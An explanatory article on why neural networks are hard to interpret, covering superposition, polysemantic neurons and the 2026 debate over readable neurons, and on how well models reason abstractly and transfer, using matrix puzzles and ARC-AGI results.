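# Why deep learning models are hard to explain, and how well they reason abstractly and transfer what they learn

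## What a neural network computes and what an explanation of it would be

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it instead of writing its rules. A programmer sets up a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the formula's outputs come close to the right ones. Image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots are all made this way. A network has millions to trillions of these numbers, and nobody writes down the rule they together define. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the insides of networks, that developers only need to design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

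That leaves two questions about any such model. The first is what rule it follows, which is the subject of explanation, or interpretability. The second is how well that rule works beyond the training examples, when the model has to reason about something new or apply what it has learned to a different task. The two questions are closely connected, even for a network with only nine numbers in it.

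### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron in a network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one more adjustable number called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The default function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs, and a "deep" network has several layers. Researchers usually count the biases among the weights, and also call them all parameters. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

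*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, works one small case through by hand. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. A single weighted sum can't do it. Raising x2 has to push the output up when x1 is 0 and down when x1 is 1, and one fixed weight cannot do both; the best-fitting sum outputs 0.5 whatever the input. Two neurons in a hidden layer, a layer between input and output, are enough:

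- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts the ones in the input, h2 is active only when that count exceeds one, and the output is the count minus twice the excess. Nine numbers define the whole network: four weights into the hidden neurons, two weights out of them, and three biases, two of which are zero.

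### How training finds the weights

The weights in the textbook's example were chosen by hand. Training has to find them, starting from small random values. This requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Here the loss can be the average squared error.

Suppose training has got everything right except v, the weight from h2 to the output, which is −1 when it should be −2. The input (1, 1) then gives 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, the other three inputs give the correct outputs, and the loss is 1/4. As a function of v, the loss is (2 + v)²/4 and its slope is (2 + v)/2, which equals 0.5 at v = −1. A positive slope means that raising v would raise the loss, so the procedure lowers v by the slope times some step size. With a step size of 0.5, v moves to −1.25 and the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. Further steps bring v closer to −2. Gradient descent repeats this step many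 times, adjusting all the weights at once.

The training procedure doesn't specify what h1 or h2 should mean. The examples specify the output but not what the layers in between should compute, which is why those layers are called "hidden". According to the textbook, gradient descent could reach other, equivalent solutions depending on the starting weights, and it would seldom find a whole-number solution like the one the book presents.

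### What a language model adds

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, applies the same ingredients to text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Each layer then adds to that vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention blocks move information between positions. For each token, they compute a weight for each earlier token and add in a weighted mix of information from those tokens' vectors, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. Feed-forward blocks consist of neurons much like h1 and h2, and work on one position at a time. After the last layer,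 the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for each step.

### Different weights, same function

Suppose we double both weights into h1 in the small network, so that h1 becomes ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2), and halve its weight into the output, so that the output becomes ½·h1 − 2·h2. The activations of h1 change from 0, 1, 1, 2 to 0, 2, 2, 4, but the outputs are still 0, 1, 1, 0. The two changes cancel for any input because the ReLU of a doubled total is double the ReLU of the total. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive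 number α, and its outgoing weights by 1/α, leaves the function unchanged.

Other changes to the weights also leave a network's output the same. Neurons can trade places within a layer if their connections move with them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings for a layer of d neurons, which for 1,000 neurons is a number with 2,568 digits. Reordering works with any activation function, whereas rescaling depends on the shape of ReLU and fails for smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds another change, duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. So a single weight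 of 2, or the 40th entry of the residual stream, has no meaning on its own.

These changes are fairly harmless for explanation. Anyone who understood the original network would understand the doubled one, where h1 still counts the ones, but in steps of two. A network with fixed weights that had no single correct description would be more troubling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for this on the same exclusive-or task. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then tried each of its possible sub-networks. Eighty-five of them reproduced the function perfectly on their own, and each allowed, on average, about 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and the like). The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network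 on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues grant that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working sub-networks in the last layers of a somewhat larger classifier of handwritten digits. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. That seems right for inputs like the ones already tried, but it is less reassuring for new kinds of input, where two explanations that have agreed so far may predict different outputs.

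### What people ask for when they ask for an explanation

A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model wants to know why the model gave that output for their input. An engineer deciding whether to release the model wants to know how it works in general. A researcher who finds something odd inside it may want to know why training produced such a model. All three want an explanation, but an answer to one is often useless to the others.

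The small network outputs 0 for (1, 1) because h2 turns on and cancels the count of two. In general, the network counts the ones and subtracts twice any excess over one. It has these weights because three textbook authors chose them; explaining the weights of a trained version would require tracing the starting weights, the examples and the path that gradient descent took. Someone who knows only what h2 did at (1, 1) can't tell what happens at (0, 1), where h2 is off. Sharkey and colleagues describe separate strands of research on single decisions and on general mechanisms.

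In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives other useful information without describing how the model works, such as a sentence of justification, a picture of which pixels mattered, or a similar past case. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. The nine-number network is transparent in the first two senses. Size matters more here than the type of model. A deep decision tree or a weighted sum with thousands of inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so Lipton objects to the common habit of calling simple model types interpretable and neural networks not.

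*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) gives three separate reasons why people fail to understand these systems. Companies and states keep their systems secret, most people cannot read code, and even an expert with full access faces a mismatch between how an algorithm optimizes over huge numbers of variables and how people reason. Publishing a model's weights removes the secrecy, and programming courses help people read code, but an expert would still have a trillion numbers to interpret. Researchers who call a neural network a black box, meaning that anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can read off its reasons, mostly have this mismatch in mind. It would exist even if every neuron had one clear function, and it would be worse if networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.

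### Faithful and plausible explanations

The small network adds its two inputs and never compares them. A natural description of it, that it "checks whether the two inputs differ", predicts all four outputs correctly but is false. When both inputs are 0.5, the network outputs 1 even though they are equal.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, have names for what went wrong. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If it is convincing and unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation at all. (That last comparison goes slightly further than theirs; they say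 it may be the worst case.)

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision. Human explanations can also sound plausible without being faithful. Lipton cites college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden discrimination.

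Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will not match it on some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than keep using counterexamples to prove that each new method is imperfect.

### Rules that agree on the examples

How well a model copes with new situations is a question about three related things.

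Abstract reasoning means inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to cases that look different. For example, a child who continues a string of red, blue, red, blue beads and then a game of clap, stamp, clap, stamp has grasped alternation, because the beads and the game look nothing alike.

Transfer is the effect of learning in one task or setting on performance in another. Knowing Spanish makes Italian easier to learn. The effect can also be harmful, as when a British pedestrian in Paris looks the wrong way before crossing.

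Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Lipton retells a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. Their model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have got less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and their lower death rate would not have lasted. Asthma was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

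Testing on held-out records would not have exposed the problem. Lipton describes the usual practice as randomly splitting one pool of examples into training and test sets, so asthma patients would have survived just as often in the test records.

The exclusive-or task has the same trouble in miniature. Here is a second network for it:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

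This network does check whether the inputs differ. On the four training inputs it outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, the same as the counting network, and both have a loss of zero. They disagree on other inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. For (2, 0), they output 0 and 2 respectively. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. These two networks show that the assumption is false on a limited set of inputs.

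A test on similar data would not help to choose between the two networks. Both still score 100% when each input is shifted by up to 0.1 in either direction and the outputs are rounded to the nearest whole number. Similarly, many different rules fit the training data of a model with billions of weights, and a model using any of them could score well on more data of the same kind. When the inputs change, it matters which rule the model has learned. Finding out requires either testing it on inputs unlike the training examples or having a faithful account of what it computes.

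## Why trained weights are hard to read

A model's weights are an obvious place to look for a faithful account of it, because together with the network's layout they determine every output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an ambitious hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program. Anyone can read the nine-number network for exclusive-or this way, but nobody has done it with a large language model. The obstacles differ in kind, and progress on one doesn't necessarily help with the others.

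### Size

Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take nearly 32,000 years, but size alone doesn't necessarily make a network unreadable. Programmers maintain some programs with tens of millions of lines because they can read one function at a time and most functions have a definable job. With enough patience or automated help, people could read a network in much the same way if its pieces had definable jobs too. Neurons are the obvious pieces to examine. Both neurons in the exclusive-or network have a clear job, but neurons in trained networks have often looked much messier.

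### One concept in many neurons

Suppose two neurons carry two features, "this text is French" and "this text is legal". French text raises both activations by 0.7. Legal text raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7. The next layer can recover both features exactly, because the sum of the activations depends only on whether the text is French and the difference only on whether it is legal. But neither neuron represents French by itself, so a researcher who watches only the first would see it rise for both French recipes and English contracts, and might conclude that the network does not separate the two features.

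*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. It compared explanations based on the network's neurons with explanations based on its principal components, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder for people to understand, because AlexNet distributes its representations over many neurons at once.

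### Many concepts in one neuron

The first neuron of the French-and-legal pair is also polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives what was long the standard explanation, that the neuron detects no underlying feature shared by cats and cars and simply ended up responding to both.

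Polysemantic neurons make single weights ambiguous. If one neuron responds to five concepts and a neuron in the next layer responds to five others, the one weight between them applies to all 25 pairs of concepts.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret than those in image classifiers. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, described a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures but argues that modern models are far more readable than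 they suggest.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for these neurons has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Olah and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely.

Their basic model receives a list x of n features, most of them zero at any one time. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, expands it again. Adding a bias b and applying ReLU gives the output:

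x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring x' as close to x as possible. Column i of W is the direction in which the model stores feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between directions i and j. This overlap is 0 if the directions are at right angles, and 1 if they are the same direction and it has length 1.

Take three features and two dimensions. The model could give two features an axis each and ignore the third. Or it could fit all three into the plane, 120° apart like the blades of a wind turbine. Any two of them then have an overlap of cos 120°, or −0.5. With the bias at zero, the model computes the following:

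| Active features | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative interference that the feature causes in the other two read-outs. When two are active, the model recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel each other out.

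Whether the overlapping 120° layout is better depends on how often features are active together. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the others, and have the value 1 when active. The 120° layout makes a total squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5p²(1 + p). The layout with two axes makes no error on two of the features. For the third, it does best by using the bias to always output the average, p, which gives an expected error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active one time in a hundred, the overlapping layout has an expected error of about 0.00015, and the other has about 0.0099, roughly 65 times as much. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. Overlap works better for rare features because it causes errors only when features appear together, which almost never happens, while ignoring a feature causes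 an error every time it appears.

This works only because ReLU removes the −0.5s from the output. Without ReLU, no arrangement of the three directions would work better than dropping one feature.

Language seems to suit superposition well, because topics such as tax law, Korean or the Titanic are absent from most passages. Larger networks also have much more room than a two-dimensional plane. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models on 1,000 features and found that each feature's direction usually ended up with a length near 1, meaning the model stored the feature properly, or near 0, meaning the model ignored it. The models tended to store the more frequent features.

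Packing concepts more tightly into neurons introduces a new kind of error, in which two concepts active together can look like a third. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of an Anthropic experiment with 400 features and 30 neurons, gives an example with five concepts arranged around two neurons. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, the combination can look like "apple".

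Superposition would also make a transformer's weights hard to read, even if a researcher had a perfect list of its features. The connections between features run through the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. Two unrelated features can therefore have a large weight between them. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights. They do nothing useful for the model, or even harm it, but they look like part of the mechanism. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence, so Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, where they could score each weight by how much it affected the output and whether it helped.

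The toy model shows that training produces overlapping features when features are rare and dimensions are limited, but it doesn't prove that polysemantic neurons in real networks arise this way. The French-and-legal neurons are polysemantic even though their two features have two dimensions and don't overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists that case, along with features that a network represents non-linearly and representations that are compositional without having features. The m numbers in the middle of the basic model don't pass through a ReLU, so they resemble a residual stream more than a layer of neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues also studied hidden neurons, and built a model that computes absolute values while its features overlap.

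### Parts that interact

Even a network with one concept per neuron could be hard to read if its parts interact. In the exclusive-or network, the effect of x2 depends on x1, so it can't be described without x1. A deep network has such interactions across dozens of layers. Many current language models also have an interaction inside each neuron, whose activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate.

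Much interpretability research assumes that features behave more simply than this. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, more of the feature means a longer step in that direction, and two features together amount to the sum of their steps. The toy model above has this built in. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis with steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered common language models toward a different task at each of four strengths, with writing in a negative tone as one of the tasks. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors in which each vector steered toward its own task, but the sum of the two steered toward an unrelated third task.

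Gradient descent built these vectors to behave badly, so similar ones may not occur when a model processes ordinary text. Hewitt sees no reason to call the vectors that other methods produce more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural". That is a fair response, but the experiment shows only that such directions exist, and Hewitt grants that some others may be truly linear. The experiment didn't measure how often a model's own activations behave this badly.

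### The case for readable neurons

A researcher writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, recalled thinking that superposition was the most important open problem in understanding networks from the inside. Researchers usually responded to it by turning from neurons to a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, trained to rewrite the activations in terms of a larger set of features. Some kept working on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoder features do.

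Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, went much further in October 2026 and argued that the field had misread its classic examples. In Cammarata's view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a newsroomamerica.com article (2026) that summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage. Another classic example came from InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in that combination so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does so, and knows of no second published example with the right structure.

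The retrained InceptionV1 is better evidence than the reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on architectural faults that overloaded the late layers and on weak tools that made those layers look worse. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car where a larger version had neurons for specific kinds. They didn't lump unrelated things together, as they should have if a shortage of neurons were the cause. This is strong evidence against the shortage explanation for image classifiers, but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to store.

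Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still look polysemantic. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. The idea explains a little too much, since a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts. The right check is to watch whether the links appear in order during training, and Cammarata reports that the pattern held in every case examined that way.

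The headline figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Activations in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job, how weak an activation the auditor still examines, and which tool the auditor uses. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text as context, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

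Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, which is fair because its percentages rest on audits that nobody had yet written up in full. Cammarata also warns against putting too much trust in any single cleanliness score, and acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What the new measurements count

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model groups neurons into experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team then had AI agents write a description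 of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron is strongly active.

These tests are much stricter than asking whether a description looks plausible. They also use a different definition of a neuron's role. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity by what drives it and what later parts of the model do with it, and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary, so two unlike texts can count as one role. This seems a sensible way to study a mechanism, but it makes their results hard to compare with the old counts. They still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic.

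*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result most directly. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3, against 37.9% in the smallest). The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no router.

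| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The model Goodfire tested also looks less sparse under this accounting, because the test left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies.

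The number of neurons a model uses per token doesn't show whether each neuron has one meaning. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token, each with a clear function, or a few hundred whose functions are unclear. But the number does affect how hard it is to read a whole computation, since even if every function were clear, someone would have to follow several hundred thousand of them to account for one token. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labeling study to test the 90% claim.

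In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found a neuron that adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output has a single function. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

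That figure is a share of sampled cases, not the polysemantic remainder of Cammarata's 90%, and a neuron that responds to many unrelated inputs can still pass the test. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), explains that a neuron only ever adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The result also depends on the J-lens, the tool that translates those vectors into words, which averages the effects of small changes to the activations over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add noise that corrupts this average, and offer an improved version.

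Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread widely across a model's neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still work out how the model recalled it. Deleting the fact would be harder, because no single neuron holds it.

Some of the disagreement may be about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model working near capacity, but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap in both places would produce too much interference, and that the residual stream needs the compression far more. The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B support the second point, since its roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons all read from and write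 to a residual stream with 4,096 entries. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons and Turner and colleagues about weights. A researcher could know what every neuron does without knowing which connections between neurons matter.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. In the newsroomamerica.com article, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the work interesting but no significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly true, because labeling each neuron falls far short of explaining how the neurons produce an answer together.

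testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the problem of inputs unlike the ones researchers have tried. People want to understand a model's insides partly in order to anticipate what it will do in new situations, whereas descriptions of neurons come from the text that someone ran through the model. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado that has a second, rare mode for tornadoes. On a sample of text without tornadoes, "Colorado" would have passed as a complete description.

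## Puzzles that test whether a model can infer a new rule

Puzzles are a convenient way to find out which rule a model has learned without reading its weights. Their designers know the intended rule and can choose test puzzles that distinguish it from other rules the model is likely to have learned instead, just as the input (0.5, 0.5) distinguished the two exclusive-or networks.

### Matrix puzzles

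Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, shows a grid of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of choices. If each row has one dot, then two, then three, the missing figure has three dots. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), David Barrett, Felix Hill and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a program that generates such puzzles with eight choices each. The program picks a relation, such as a steady increase, and an attribute to apply it to, such as the size or number of shapes.

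Since the program controlled every ingredient of the puzzles, the researchers could withhold some from training. When training and test puzzles came from the same mix, their best network was right about 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It did about as well when training used every other value of an attribute and the test used the values in between. But when training used only the lower half of the values, such as the smaller sizes, and the test used the upper half, accuracy fell to about 17%. A general rule for "gets bigger along the row" would have worked for big shapes too, so the network must have learned something narrower. Barrett's networks trained from scratch on matrices alone, so their scores are weak evidence about a chatbot of 2026.

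A puzzle can also have a shortcut that its designers overlooked. Chi Zhang and colleagues made each wrong answer in RAVEN, a 2019 set of matrix puzzles, by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong ones include a small black triangle, a large gray triangle and a large black circle. Most of the eight choices are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the right answer without looking at the matrix by picking the choice with the most common attributes. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021) that networks could learn this shortcut. A network that saw only the answer choices scored above 90%, but dropped to about chance after Hu's team rebuilt the choices so that the right one no longer stood out.

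### A few examples of one new rule

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knows at the start and how much practice it gets. He argued that skill itself is the wrong measure, because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, and the resulting system may be useless for anything else.

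The test that came with the paper is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task gives a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, explains the design in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every task is unique, so solvers can't memorize answers, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks assume only "core knowledge", such as what an object is and some basic geometry.

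Here is a small invented puzzle of this type. The digits stand for colors, with 0 as the background.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 0 0 → 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 → 0 0 6 | 4 0 1 → ? |
| Middle row | 2 0 0 → 0 0 2 | 5 0 0 → 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 → ? |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 | 5 5 0 → 0 5 5 | 6 0 0 → 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 → ? |

The first two examples fit a rule that mirrors the grid from left to right. Example 3 rules this out, because mirroring would leave the top 6 in the middle. Under the intended rule, colored cells slide right until they hit the edge or another colored cell, so the test rows become 0 4 1, 0 0 1 and 0 0 0.

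But sorting the digits in each row from smallest to largest also fits all three examples, and it would turn the top row of the test into 0 1 4. People are unlikely to consider this rule because they see sliding squares rather than numbers, but a language model often receives the grid as digits. More examples could exclude sorting, but no finite number can exclude every unintended rule, so a puzzle like this also tests whether the solver and the designer find the same rules natural.

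### How the first two versions fell

Language models scored very low on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Systems built for the test did better. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the winner of a 2020 contest on the machine-learning competition platform Kaggle scored about 20% with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the examples from the puzzle it is trying to solve.

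In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private tasks meant to detect overfitting. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, and earlier models may have had less training on them. Chollet still called the result a surprising jump, and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

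ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take more steps. People need about five minutes per task, compared with half a minute for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, gives the best score among 1,455 teams as 24%, at $0.20 per task. Systems that could use the largest commercial models improved faster. By late December 2025, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

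The competition entries caught up within a year. The foundation released its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. Three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this was the first time anyone had won that prize. ARC Prize bars internet access during the evaluation, so entrants can't send the puzzles to Claude or GPT and must submit a model that runs on the competition's hardware.

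Another highly ranked system, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, runs an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four graphics processors. Several agents work on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that turn input grids into output grids. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Someone could read such a program to see what rule the system had inferred, which is much harder to do from the model's weights. The program wouldn't show how the model came up with the rule, though.

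Far smaller systems can solve part of the test. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to account for the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public tasks at $0.000035 each. A system can therefore get a modest score on ARC-AGI-2 without broad knowledge if it searches well through the right kinds of rule.

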